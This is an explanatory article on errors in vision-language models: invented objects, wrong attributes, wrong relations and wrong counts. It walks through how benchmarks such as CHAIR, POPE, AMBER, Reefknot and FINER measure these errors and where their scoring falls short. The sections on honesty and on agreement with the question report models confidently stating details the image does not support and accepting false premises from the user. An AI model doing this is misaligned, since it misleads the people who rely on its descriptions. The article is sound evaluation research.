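# Attribute, relation and counting errors in vision-language models, and whether the models claim more than they see

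## What a vision-language model can get wrong about a picture

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text as input and answers in text. People use these models to caption photographs, read charts and medical scans, and find out what is in front of them when they cannot see it. The answers are fluent but sometimes false, and papers usually call a false statement about an image a "hallucination". In simple tests, current models seldom describe an object that isn't there. More often they give a real object the wrong colour or material, misstate how two objects are related, or get the number wrong, all in the same tone as their correct answers. Most of the research covers models with downloadable weights and between 3 and 38 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so the findings may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

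### From pixels to words

Most current models consist of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder cuts the image into small squares called patches, which are 16 by 16 pixels in an example from Vo's textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026). It flattens each patch into a list of numbers and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get one vector per patch. A transformer, the type of network also used in language models, then mixes information between patches through "attention", which updates each vector with a weighted blend of the others. For example, the vector for a patch of icing comes to include some information about the cake around it.

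These vectors have the wrong length for the language model, so the projector converts them. In LLaVA, an early open model, the projector is a single matrix. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, write the step as

Z = g(X),  H = W · Z

where X is the image, g the encoder, Z its output, W the trained matrix and H the vectors that the language model receives. In the LLaVA-1.5 version that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes, one image becomes 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers, and the projector stretches each to 5,120 numbers, the length of a word vector in that language model. Newer designs are more elaborate. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a small network in that model family merges every 2 × 2 block of encoder outputs into one vector, and a side channel feeds features from three levels of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. Fine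 detail can get lost at any of these steps.

From here on, the language model handles the image much as it handles text. In Qwen2.5-VL, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) summarises it, patch vectors sit in the context alongside the vectors for tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model works with. The model processes the whole sequence and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. A standard function, the softmax, turns the logits z into probabilities:

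p(token k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. For a whole answer x₁ … x_L, the probability is the product

p(answer | image, question) = ∏ p(xᵢ | image, question, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

The image appears in every factor, but the formula doesn't fix how much the image affects the result. A token can be chosen because of the patches, because of the words just before it, or because it is common in similar sentences. A model's language prior is what it would answer from the wording and its general knowledge, without the image. Grounding is the degree to which a statement depends on the image. The printed word also doesn't show its probability, so a token chosen with a probability of 0.51 looks the same as one chosen with 0.99.

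Training probably adds to the assured tone, at least in LLaVA's case. Liu and colleagues lacked a large set of conversations about images, so they gave text-only versions of OpenAI's GPT models the captions and object coordinates of each photograph and had them write the conversations. The GPT models wrote the answers "in a tone as if the assistant is seeing the image". Of the 158,000 examples, 58,000 were question-and-answer conversations, for which the team included only questions with definite answers. The training data therefore contains many confident descriptions but almost no replies saying that the photograph does not show what the user wants to know.

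### Four errors on one photograph

A photograph shows a man in a blue shirt sitting behind a white cake with three lit candles, his mouth closed. *Attention at Rest Stays at Rest* (Gong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scene to show that identifying relations takes more than recognising objects. Recognising the man, the cake and the candles is not enough to determine whether he is blowing the candles out.

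| Error | False sentence | What is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object existence error | "A dog is sitting next to the man." | There is no dog. |
| Attribute error | "The cake is brown." | The cake is there, but it is white. |
| Relation error | "The man is blowing out the candles." | Man and candles are there, but he is not blowing. |
| Counting error | "There are five candles on the cake." | There are candles, but three of them. |

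We can write the scene compactly as triplets of the form (object, relation, object), such as (man, sits behind, cake) and (candles, stand on, cake). Objects also have attributes. The man has a blue shirt, the cake is white, and the candles are lit and number three. An existence error adds an object that isn't in the picture, an attribute error changes an object's attribute, and a relation error changes the middle term of a triplet.

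Wu, Chung and colleagues (2024) use this notation to define hallucinations in *Unified Triplet-Level Hallucination Evaluation for Large Vision-Language Models*. Let V be the set of objects in the image and E the set of relations among them. A triplet (v₁, e, v₂) from a model's answer is an object hallucination if v₁ or v₂ is missing from V, and a relation hallucination if both objects are in V but e is not in E. If the objects and the relation all occur in the image but not in that combination, they call it a prediction error. "The cake stands on the candles" would be one, though in ordinary terms it is a wrong relation. The scheme handles attributes less neatly, because an "object" can be a phrase such as "brown cake". V contains no brown cake, so a literal reading of the rule would classify the wrong colour as an object hallucination.

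Papers also differ in how they classify errors of number, position and action. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that covers existence, attributes and relations, treats number and action as attributes, along with colour and shape. It uses "relation" only for whether two objects are in direct contact. Under that scheme, wrongly saying that the man blows out the candles is an attribute error. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) also lists quantity and actions among the attributes but puts false positions under relations. *HalLoc* (2025) classifies by how many objects are involved, so a door's position at the left of the image is an attribute and a mirror's position above a sink is a relation. In *Hal-Eval* (2024), saying that a lamp is "behind" the desk when it is on the desk is likewise a relation error.

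Other schemes group these errors differently. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) treats number as an attribute, and a cup wrongly placed on a table as an attribute error too, although it has a separate category for relations. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) puts number and location at the object level, together with object type. *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) has ten sub-types, with counting under "detection" and relative position under "localization".

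One paper's "attribute" score may average colours with counts, and two papers' "relation" scores may cover entirely different kinds of question. It is therefore safer to classify errors by the question the model was given. A wrong number is a counting error, whatever category it appears under in the paper, and a wrong position relative to another object is a relation error.

### How invented objects became the standard target

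Before 2018, researchers mostly scored captions by comparing their wording with human-written captions. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) showed that a caption naming an absent object can score higher under this method than a correct one. For a photograph of a woman on the phone, one model's caption seated her on a bench that was not there, while another model's caption mentioned no bench. The caption with the bench scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a common measure of wording similarity, and the correct one scored 0.54.

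Their own measure, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), counts the invented objects directly:

CHAIRi = invented objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = sentences with at least one invented object / all sentences

The bench caption mentions a woman, a phone and a bench, one of them invented, so its CHAIRi is 0.33 and its CHAIRs is 1. Lower scores are better. To determine what is really in each picture, the team used MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. A program splits each caption into words, makes them singular and maps synonyms onto the 80 kinds ("player" becomes "person"), while making sure that a hot dog does not count as a dog. It takes the true objects from both the labels and the human captions, because either source alone misses objects and so inflates the error rate. For the captioning models of 2018, 7.4% to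 17.7% of captions contained an invented object, depending on the model.

CHAIR does not measure anything else. The caption "A man in a red shirt blows out five candles on a brown cake" has four false details, but it gets a perfect score of zero because the person and the cake are both in the photograph and candles are not among the 80 kinds of object CHAIR checks.

CHAIR is also sensitive to caption length. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked LLaVA first for a "short caption" and then for a "brief description". The second wording lengthened the captions by about 40% and raised CHAIRi from 10.5% to 18.8%. Researchers still use the measure, but not always on the same unit of text. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) computes CHAIRs over whole captions of up to 512 tokens, and a caption that long has far more room for a mistake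 than the single sentences used in 2018.

As a steadier alternative, Li and colleagues proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which replaces the caption with questions such as "Is there a cake in the image?" They took 500 MSCOCO photographs and wrote six questions for each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The difficulty lies in the choice of absent objects, and POPE has three settings for it:

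- Random: any absent object. For the birthday photograph this might be a train.
- Popular: the objects that are most frequent in the whole collection and missing from this image, such as a car.
- Adversarial: absent objects that most often appear together with the ones in the image, such as a fork.

The team based the last two settings on patterns it had noticed in captions from four models. About half of the invented objects were among the ten most common kinds in MSCOCO. In scenes with a dining table, more than half of the invented objects were among the ten kinds that most often appear with one.

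The scoring counts correct "yes" answers as true positives (TP), "yes" answers about absent objects as false positives (FP), correct "no" answers as true negatives (TN), and "no" answers about objects that are present as false negatives (FN).

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

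F1, POPE's main metric, overrates a model that agrees with everything. In the original study, MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to every question in the popular and adversarial settings. Its accuracy was 50%, the same as chance, but its recall was 100% and its F1 was 66.7%. The problem is visible in its false-positive rate, which was also 100%. Benchmarks also differ in which answer they count as "positive". *AMBER* computes precision and recall on the questions whose right answer is "no", so high recall there means that a model rejects false suggestions.

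POPE is easy to run and needs no parsing of free text. Models' answers to its questions also agreed well with their captions: InstructBLIP answered "no" about 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions, while MiniGPT-4 mentioned 5 of 1,445. Li and colleagues left number, attributes and positions to future work. The existence test nevertheless became a standard benchmark, and by 2025 it was nearly saturated. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel all 500 images. They found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" labels. With the corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth among 17 open models. Many of the models got more than 90% right both on objects that were present and on objects that were absent. Small gaps near the top of a POPE ranking may therefore reflect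 the labels more than the models, and even a perfect score would not show whether a model can tell three candles from five.

### What honesty could mean here

The four error types are mismatches between a sentence and a photograph, while honesty concerns whether a sentence matches the evidence the model had for it. In people, honesty involves beliefs and intentions, and whether a model has either is a hard question. Three narrower standards apply whether or not it does.

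A model's description should not contradict the model's own evidence. If its internal vectors encode a closed mouth, the description should not include "he is blowing out the candles". Where the evidence is weak, the description should show uncertainty, for instance by calling a shirt in dim light "dark, perhaps navy". If the model is asked about something for which it has no evidence, such as the filling of an uncut cake, it should answer that the photograph does not show it.

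Honesty in this sense is different from accuracy. A model that answers "lemon" about the filling may be right even though it has no evidence for the answer. If a model's encoder turned the blue shirt grey and the model then reports a grey shirt, the report is wrong but faithful to the model's evidence. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls an object in a caption an intrinsic hallucination if the image shows that the object is wrong or absent, and an extrinsic one if the image doesn't show enough to tell. The lemon answer resembles the extrinsic case. POPE cannot include extrinsic cases because the right answer to every question is "yes" or "no".

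"Confabulation" is a better word than "hallucination" for a fluent, confident statement that the image does not support. Chen and colleagues note in their survey that psychologists use "hallucination" for a vivid experience of perceiving something without any external stimulus, so the word suggests an error in perception. Neurologists use "confabulation" when patients fill gaps in memory with accounts they do not know to be false. The term implies no intent to deceive and leaves open where the error came from.

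A false statement about an image may have one of three sources. In misperception, the model misreads the image, so the vectors reaching the language model are already wrong. In override, the model has the right evidence internally, but something else outweighs it, typically the language prior. In unsupported assertion, the model makes a claim without any evidence. Only misperception is compatible with an honest report. The remedies also differ, since a sharper encoder might correct misperception but would not help with override, where the model already has the right information.

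A wrong answer alone does not show which of the three problems caused it. Suppose a model states that the man is blowing out the candles. The encoder may have represented his closed lips as pursed. Or the vectors may have represented his lips correctly, but "birthday cake" earlier in the sentence raised the score of "blowing". Or the picture may show him from behind, with his mouth out of view. A benchmark would record the same error in all three cases.

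Rohrbach and colleagues made an early attempt to find out where captioning errors come from. They trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone, then checked which model's predictions a captioning model's mistakes resembled. In one case, the caption was "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but the picture had no fork. The image-only model had predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the word-only model's top prediction was "fork". Across variants of one captioning system, those that named more absent objects made errors more like the word-only model's. Errors also resembled the word-only model's more early in training and the image-only model's more later on, which suggests that the captioning models learned to produce fluent language before they learned to use the image.

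A much newer paper, *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), reports a similar pattern from training models that feed raw patches straight into the language model. In an 8-billion-parameter version, the share of attention that one middle layer gave to the image stayed low at first and then jumped from 0.217 to 0.645. The team hypothesizes that the text does not attend to the image vectors until they become informative. This would slow the vectors' learning, because they receive a training signal only through the text that attends to them.

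In the fork example, the 2018 method makes misperception a less likely explanation, since a model with only the image to go on did not predict a fork. But the method cannot distinguish override from unsupported assertion. Both prediction models are separate from the captioning system, so they cannot show whether that system had evidence against the fork or no evidence either way. To find out, researchers have to examine the model's internal vectors, alter the picture and see whether the answer changes to match, or ask about things that the picture does not show.

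## Results from yes/no and multiple-choice tests

Closed questions have a fixed set of possible answers, so a program can score thousands of them without interpreting free text. POPE uses such questions to test whether models report objects that aren't in the image. Similar tests now exist for attributes and relations, and most models do worse on them than on objects. The size of the gap depends a good deal on how the researchers chose the wrong answers.

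### Choosing between two captions

Some of the first tests of this kind were for CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that doesn't generate text. It turns an image and a caption into vectors and scores how well they match. LLaVA and many later models reuse its image encoder. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) paired two images with two captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". CLIP and similar models had to match the captions to the images and scored close to chance or below it.

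Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) built a much larger set called ARO in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words*. Each question in its relation and attribute tests has one image, a true caption and a false caption. In the relation test, the false caption swaps two objects, so a horse eating grass becomes grass eating a horse. In the attribute test, it swaps two attributes. Guessing gives 50%, and CLIP did only a little better on either test.

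However, a model can reject a caption in which grass eats a horse without seeing the image. A baseline that read only the captions scored higher than CLIP on both tests. A high score on ARO is therefore not evidence that a model used the image. CLIP's poor result still counts against it, since it did worse with the image than the baseline did without it. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) responded with *SugarCrepe*, for which a language model wrote fluent, plausible false captions and the team removed those that could be identified as false from the text alone.

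The same problem affects vision-language models, whose language component is much better than CLIP's at spotting an absurd sentence. In *MMRel*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) criticise ARO for this problem, and most later tests try to make the wrong answers believable.

### Yes/no questions sorted by error type

For AMBER, Wang and colleagues asked nine models template questions about 1,004 photographs. The relation questions are only about whether two objects touch. Judging by the published F1 scores, questions about whether an object is present look much easier than those about attributes or relations. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model of 2023, scored 94.5 on existence, 82.2 on attributes and 83.2 on relations, and LLaVA-1.5 scored 83.3, 64.6 and 65.6.

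Part of that gap comes from the scoring. All the existence questions are about absent objects, so "no" is always right. With "no" as AMBER's positive answer, precision on existence is close to 100% whatever the model does, and this raises F1. The false-positive rate, which is 100% minus AMBER's recall, gives a fairer comparison:

| Model | Absent objects accepted | False attributes accepted | False contacts accepted |
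| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.5% | 49.0% | 39.8% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 19.6% | 38.5% | 59.4% |
| InstructBLIP | 19.8% | 23.3% | 16.4% |
| Qwen-VL | 16.5% | 20.8% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4V | 10.4% | 9.4% | 9.7% |

The open models mostly fit the expected pattern, but GPT-4V does not. It accepted false attributes and false contacts no more often than absent objects. Its F1 is lower on attributes and contacts because about a quarter of its "no" answers rejected something that was true.

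In *FIHA*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) generated the questions automatically. Their software extracts objects, attributes and relations from a caption or the image itself and inserts them into templates. On questions made from the captions of MSCOCO photographs, GPT-4V got 90.8% right for objects, 83.6% for attributes and 66.2% for relations. LLaVA-1.5-13B got 70.8%, 34.3% and 42.1%.

Scores below 50% are surprising on largely yes/no questions, and a scoring rule partly explains them. If a model wrongly answers that there is no bicycle, FIHA also marks its answers about the bicycle's colour and position as wrong, even if they are right. The rule is logical, but it counts object errors as attribute and relation errors too. It lowered MiniGPT-4's overall accuracy by 62.6%, so that model's scores by question type are of very little use. The reduction was 6.0% for GPT-4V and 2.7% for LLaVA-1.5-13B,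 which seems too small to explain LLaVA's very low attribute scores. Yan and colleagues also point to the large number of misleading negative questions in the set.

R-Bench has a more careful comparison. Wu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Analyzing Relationship Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models*, used photographs from a captioning test set, to reduce the chance that models had trained on them, and kept 11,651 questions after two weeks of manual filtering. For each question about a relation in the image as a whole, they wrote two POPE-style questions about objects. All four models they tested did worse on the relations:

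| Model | Accuracy, objects | Accuracy, relations | False-positive rate, objects | False-positive rate, relations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 78.3% | 71.2% | 41% | 54% |
| InstructBLIP | 78.8% | 69.3% | 39% | 58% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 77.1% | 73.7% | 38% | 45% |
| Qwen-VL | 86.6% | 79.2% | 6% | 27% |

The false-positive rates follow from the published accuracy and recall. In a set with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions,

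false-positive rate = 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy

LLaVA-1.5 recognised 96.9% of true relations and 97.8% of present objects. Nearly all of its extra errors on relations compared with objects therefore came from accepting false statements.

The team also drew a red box and a green box on each image and asked about the relation between the two marked objects. Accuracy dropped to between 52% and 59%, and LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" 92% of the time. The boxes may have caused some of this, because in a separate check the four models correctly named the object inside a box only 71% to 76% of the time. However, some of the answers counted as errors were synonyms, such as "bike" for "bicycle".

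MMRel separates spatial, action and comparative relations, which other tests combine. It has about 15,000 yes/no questions and 7,500 open-ended ones, on real and generated images. The spatial questions cover left, right, on or over, and under, and their false versions swap the two objects. For the action questions, the researchers used GPT-3.5 to write plausible alternatives, such as "man bakes cake" for "man eats cake", and then checked them by hand. The comparative questions cover differences such as which object is larger.

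On real photographs, LLaVA-1.5 scored 50.5% on spatial relations, 67.7% on actions and 61.7% on comparisons. GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, scored 59.1% on spatial relations and 94.8% on comparisons. Its published score for actions is 79.7%, but all four numbers in that row match the row for spatial relations on one set of generated images, so one of the two rows is probably a misprint.

GPT-4o's accuracy on the spatial test was near chance, at 59.1%, because it accepted most statements, whether true or false, and not because it was guessing. Its recall was 98%, which at that accuracy implies a false-positive rate of about 80%. If each true statement has its reverse in the set, as the design implies, GPT-4o must have accepted both versions, such as "the dog is left of the cat" and "the cat is left of the dog", for at least 78% of the pairs.

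Accepting both statements suggests that the model's answer depended very little on where the animals were. A model that had only misread the positions would normally reject the true statement and accept the false one. The model may have had no usable evidence of position, or a tendency to agree may have outweighed that evidence. The test cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

### Reefknot: is "behind" harder than "eating"?

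*Reefknot* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides relations differently, into perceptive and cognitive ones. Perceptive relations concern location, such as "behind", "on" and "in". Cognitive relations are actions or states, such as "eating", "watching" and "sleeping in". The team took triplets such as (boy, eating, pizza) from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people have labelled objects and the relations among them. They filtered out noisy triplets and used ChatGPT to help sort the relations into the two groups.

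The result is a set of 21,880 questions on 11,084 images, in three formats:

- Yes/no: the model confirms or rejects a relation, with one true and one false version for each triplet.
- Multiple choice: the model picks the relation from four options, one of them right and three random.
- Open answer: the model states the relation in its own words. A smaller language model then checks whether the answer and the label imply each other.

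Four experts reviewed every question at least three times and removed those a model could answer without the image, such as whether a window is on a wall.

The team then measured error rates for 12 models, from the 4.2-billion-parameter Phi-3-vision to GPT-4o. It concluded that models make more perceptive errors than cognitive ones, "consistently" by 10%, across all models and settings. The published error rates do not support that. Averages over the 12 models come out as follows:

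| Format | Perceptive errors | Cognitive errors | Models with more perceptive errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes/no | 37.2% | 32.5% | 11 of 12 |
| Multiple choice | 54.6% | 25.9% | 12 of 12 |
| Open answer | 58.4% | 58.5% | 6 of 12 |

Overall, the error rate was about 10 points higher on perceptive questions than on cognitive ones, but most of that gap came from multiple choice. On yes/no questions, no model had a gap as large as 10 points, and the 34-billion-parameter Yi-VL made slightly more errors on cognitive questions. In open answers, there was no average difference. GPT-4o had the largest reversal, getting 42.7% of perceptive questions and 48.8% of cognitive ones wrong. In multiple choice, it got 40.9% of perceptive questions wrong but only 11.5% of cognitive ones.

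The random wrong options are a more likely explanation for the gap than the content of training captions. Zheng and colleagues suggest that these captions describe actions in detail and leave out positions that people take for granted, but if that were the main cause, the gap should also appear when models answer in their own words. When the question is how a boy relates to a pizza and the options are "eating", "parked on", "flying over" and "growing from", a model can find the answer from the language prior alone. When the question is how a cup relates to a table and the options are "on", "near", "behind" and "under", all four are plausible, and "near" may also be true. Multiple choice thus makes cognitive relations look easy in the same way that ARO's absurd captions did.

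The automatic check on open answers can reject a correct answer that differs from the label, such as "holding" when a boy is labeled as "eating" a pizza. On average, more than half of the open answers counted as errors, but some of these probably described a different relation correctly. The team noticed that Qwen-VL in particular gave many answers unrelated to the label, and attributed this to its training.

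Reefknot gives good evidence that these 12 models often got relations wrong in every format. Even GPT-4o got 26% of cognitive and 33% of perceptive yes/no questions wrong, where guessing would get 50% wrong. Reefknot does not reliably show which kind of relation is harder. It also found that models tended to assign lower probabilities to their wrong answers, which is relevant to reducing these errors.

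### FINER: one false detail in a true description

Questions in POPE, AMBER and R-Bench each mention one object, attribute or relation, but people often ask longer questions. *FINER* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, CVPR 2026) tested whether models notice a single false detail among several true ones.

They start from a scene graph, a list of the objects in an image with their attributes and the relations between them. People had already drawn up the graphs for 560 photographs from a set called CompreCap. For 5,000 more from a set called DOCCI, Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash extracted the graph from a long human-written caption. A language model then proposes four wrong alternatives for each element, such as a hamster, a turtle, a parrot and a squirrel for a puppy.

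Some of the alternatives meant to be wrong were true. For one image, "ground" was proposed as a wrong answer in place of "wall", but the ground was also visible. To catch such cases, the team had a large vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, pick the true element from the five candidates. If it confidently picked a supposedly wrong one, the language model wrote a replacement.

Every question comes in a true and a false version, each with five options. One photograph shows a puppy and a cat looking out of a door. The pair of questions about its objects works like this:

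| | True version | False version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Can you see …" | cat, door, **door frame**, floor, puppy and bag | cat, door, **pillar**, floor, puppy and bag |
| "Yes, I can see …" (the same list) | Correct | Wrong |
| "No, but I can see …" (the list with one item changed) | Pillar, archway, baseboard or banister: all wrong | Door frame: correct. Archway, baseboard or banister: wrong |

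Three models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-1.6-7B and InternVL3.5-14B, chose "yes" for the false version. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a commercial model from Google, picked the door frame.

A model gets credit only if it answers both versions correctly. For N pairs,

paired accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ c(qᵢ⁺) · c(qᵢ⁻)

where qᵢ⁺ is the true version, qᵢ⁻ the false one, and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Random choice gives 1/5 × 1/5 = 4%. A cleverer guesser could first pick "yes" or "no" at random and then, for "no", one of the four options. As the supplement to *FINER* works out, that strategy scores 1/2 × (1/2 × 1/4) = 6.25%. A model that always answers "yes" scores zero, so this measure removes the advantage that F1 gives to agreeable models.

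Before building the full benchmark, the team ran a simpler experiment on InternVL3.5-14B, using seven levels of yes/no questions whose correct answer was always "no". For a picture of a cat on a chair, the level 1 question was whether the model could see a wolf. The level 2 question gave the wrong colour for the cat's coat. The level 5 question correctly described the cat's coat, head and ears but placed the cat below the chair instead of on it. At level 7, the only false detail was the colour of the chair.

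Accuracy on 320 CompreCap samples fell from about 80% at level 1 to about 20% at levels 5 to 7. On 1,687 DOCCI samples, it fell from about 58% to about 15%. The correct answer was always "no", so every error was a false positive, and the false-positive rate on the CompreCap samples rose from roughly 20% to roughly 80%.

In the experiment, the false detail changes from an object to an attribute to a relation as the questions get longer, so some of the decline could come from relations being harder. But levels 2 to 4 all have a false attribute, with more true detail before it at each level, and accuracy fell steadily across the levels. In the main benchmark, which keeps the type of error fixed, accuracy also dropped as the number of elements grew, though much less for objects than for attributes or relations.

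These are the paired accuracies of models without the team's own extra training:

| Model | CompreCap: objects | CompreCap: attributes | CompreCap: relations | DOCCI: objects | DOCCI: attributes | DOCCI: relations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 25.3% | 13.0% | 7.6% | 10.1% | 12.3% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.2% | 62.5% | 30.1% | 48.7% | 47.5% | 36.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 75.0% | 72.5% | 49.8% | 58.1% | 54.3% | 41.8% |
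| InternVL3.5-14B | 74.5% | 68.1% | 47.0% | 58.6% | 55.9% | 41.4% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 77.8% | 78.1% | 66.8% | 62.3% | 64.8% | 54.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 75.7% | 77.3% | 77.8% | 64.4% | 64.5% | 56.7% |

All the open models did worse on relations than on objects in both sets. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the two smaller InternVL models, the gap on CompreCap was 25 to 39 points, even though the object questions listed 3.3 objects on average and the relation questions only 1.6 relations. Scores on attributes were much closer to those on objects, and the 38-billion-parameter InternVL did slightly better on attributes.

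The gap between objects and relations narrows as the models get better. InternVL3.5-38B scored 3 points higher than the 14-billion-parameter version on CompreCap objects, but 20 points higher on relations. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored slightly higher on relations than on objects in CompreCap, though 8 points lower on relations in DOCCI. Difficulty with relations looks more like a weakness of smaller models than a permanent limit of vision-language models. Some older models that their developers had tuned to reduce hallucination scored below 2% on CompreCap relations.

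A fourth kind of FINER question has the false detail in its premise. For example, the model sees a dog with brown fur under a table and is asked what the dog with yellow fur is standing under. The right answer is the option that corrects the colour, so "the table" counts as wrong. InternVL3.5-14B got 68.1% of the CompreCap attribute pairs right when the question was whether it could see the object as described, but 21.8% when the false attribute was in the premise of a "what" question. Gemini-2.5-Flash fell from 77.3% to 58.2%.

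Both formats use the same kind of false attributes, so poor visual perception is unlikely to explain most of that fall. The models often fail to correct a kind of false premise that they can reject when asked about it directly. The benchmark may be a little too strict, since a person who answers "the table" could be ignoring an irrelevant mistake about the colour. But the correction is among the five options, and human participants got 95% of these pairs right on CompreCap and 90% on DOCCI.

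Those human scores come from a small study with four participants and 20 questions for each of eight settings. People scored between 90% and 97.5% in every setting. Some of their mistakes were careless, and others came from ambiguous descriptions, such as a choice between a dog's "floppy ears that hang down" and "bald ears that flap sideways".

### Agreement with the question

Almost all of these results show a preference for "yes". On Reefknot's yes/no questions, MiniCPM, the best open model in that study, wrongly answered "yes" twice as often as it wrongly answered "no". When *FINER* repeated its seven-level experiment with multiple-choice questions, false positives again far outnumbered false negatives.

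In a yes/no test, the question supplies the false statement, and the model only has to agree with it. A model that wrongly agrees that a man is blowing out candles might never have written that in its own description of the image. The test therefore measures how easily a model accepts a false suggestion, which is a problem for anyone who asks leading questions, but not how often the model makes things up on its own.

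The bias also makes single scores hard to interpret. A model with 59% accuracy could perceive images poorly but have no bias, or it could perceive them fairly well but answer yes to most questions. Published precision and recall help distinguish these cases, as with GPT-4o on MMRel. FINER's pairs go further by requiring a model to accept a true statement and reject a false one about the same image.

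Multiple choice reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since one of FINER's options still begins with "yes", and it adds other biases unrelated to what is in the picture. MiniCPM tended to pick option D on Reefknot. In FINER, accuracy also depended on where the false detail appeared in the question. When the question listed three objects, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's paired accuracy was about 15% lower if the last object was the false one than if the first was.

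### Wrong labels and unequal wrong answers

Correcting the labels in POPE can change which of two models scores higher. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, InternVL3.5-14B scored 89.5% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 86.4% on the original labels. On RePOPE, Neuhaus and Hein's corrected version, they scored 91.8% and 92.4%.

POPE's labels only have to record whether an object is present. Labels for attributes and relations are harder to get right, because "brown" shades into "orange" and a cup can be both "on" and "near" a table. FINER asked InternVL3.5-8B whether each true element of the human-written CompreCap graphs was in the image, and the model agreed for 96.4% of objects, 91.5% of attributes and 82.8% of relations. Some of the disagreements must be the model's mistakes and others questionable labels, but the figures do not show in what proportion. Yan and colleagues had people check a sample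 of FIHA's automatically generated questions, and the answers were right for 96% of those from MSCOCO captions and 94.1% of those from captions of street scenes in dense fog.

An error rate of a few percent cannot explain gaps of 25 points or more, such as those between object and relation scores on CompreCap for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the two smaller InternVL models. It could easily explain a gap of 2 points, such as Gemini-2.5-Flash's advantage on CompreCap relations.

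A deeper problem with comparing error types is that there is no common scale for how wrong an answer is. Mistaking a cat for a wolf is a bigger error than mistaking "behind" for "beside". If the false relations in a test are subtler than the false objects, a model will score lower on relations even if it recognizes both equally well.

FINER offers a rough check. When Qwen2.5-VL-72B had to pick the true element from the five candidates, its accuracy on CompreCap was 89.8% for objects, 91.1% for attributes and 94.1% for relations. On DOCCI it was 89.5%, 88.3% and 82.8%. The wrong relations were the easiest to rule out in CompreCap and the hardest in DOCCI. Gemini-2.5-Flash also did best on relations in CompreCap and worst on them in DOCCI, so its two results probably reflect the wrong options more than Gemini's ability. The check isn't independent, because the same Qwen model helped filter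 those options.

The check is further evidence that relations are a real weakness for the smaller models. They did far worse on CompreCap relations than on objects, even though the wrong relations were easier for a bigger model to reject. Another multiple-choice test, CRPE, has questions about the subject, relation or object of a triplet such as (man, sits behind, cake). All four open models that Xiao and colleagues ran on it were worst at the relation. InternVL3.5-14B, for example, scored 77.2% on the subject, 60.7% on the relation and 73.3% on the object.

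The evidence about attributes is less consistent. In 2023, most models did worse on AMBER's attribute questions than on its existence questions. The supplement to *FINER* reports newer scores that reverse this order. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 84.1% on existence, 95.7% on attributes and 75.6% on relations, and three other open models also scored higher on attributes than on existence. A reversal this large on the same benchmark is surprising, and swapped column labels would explain it. If the labels are right, attributes are no longer the weak point on AMBER's fairly simple questions.

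Questions about whether an object is present also vary in difficulty with the images used. InternVL3.5-14B scored 89.5% on POPE but only 55.8% on DASH, which searches a very large image collection for pictures likely to make models see an object that is not there. Models seldom invent objects when asked simple questions about ordinary photographs, but they often do on images selected to cause that error.

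### Scores of larger and newer models

Most of the systems above are open models or commercial ones from 2023 and 2024. The newest comparison by error type that includes large commercial models is MIOH, by Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark*. It has 3,484 questions on existence, counting, attributes and position, and each question comes with several images. A model might have to find the image with exactly three zebras, add up the cars across all the images, or pick out the one that shows a dog next to a cat. The team tested 29 models:

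| | Existence | Counting | Attributes | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 49.1% | 57.8% | 67.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 75.4% | 57.5% | 57.9% | 66.6% |
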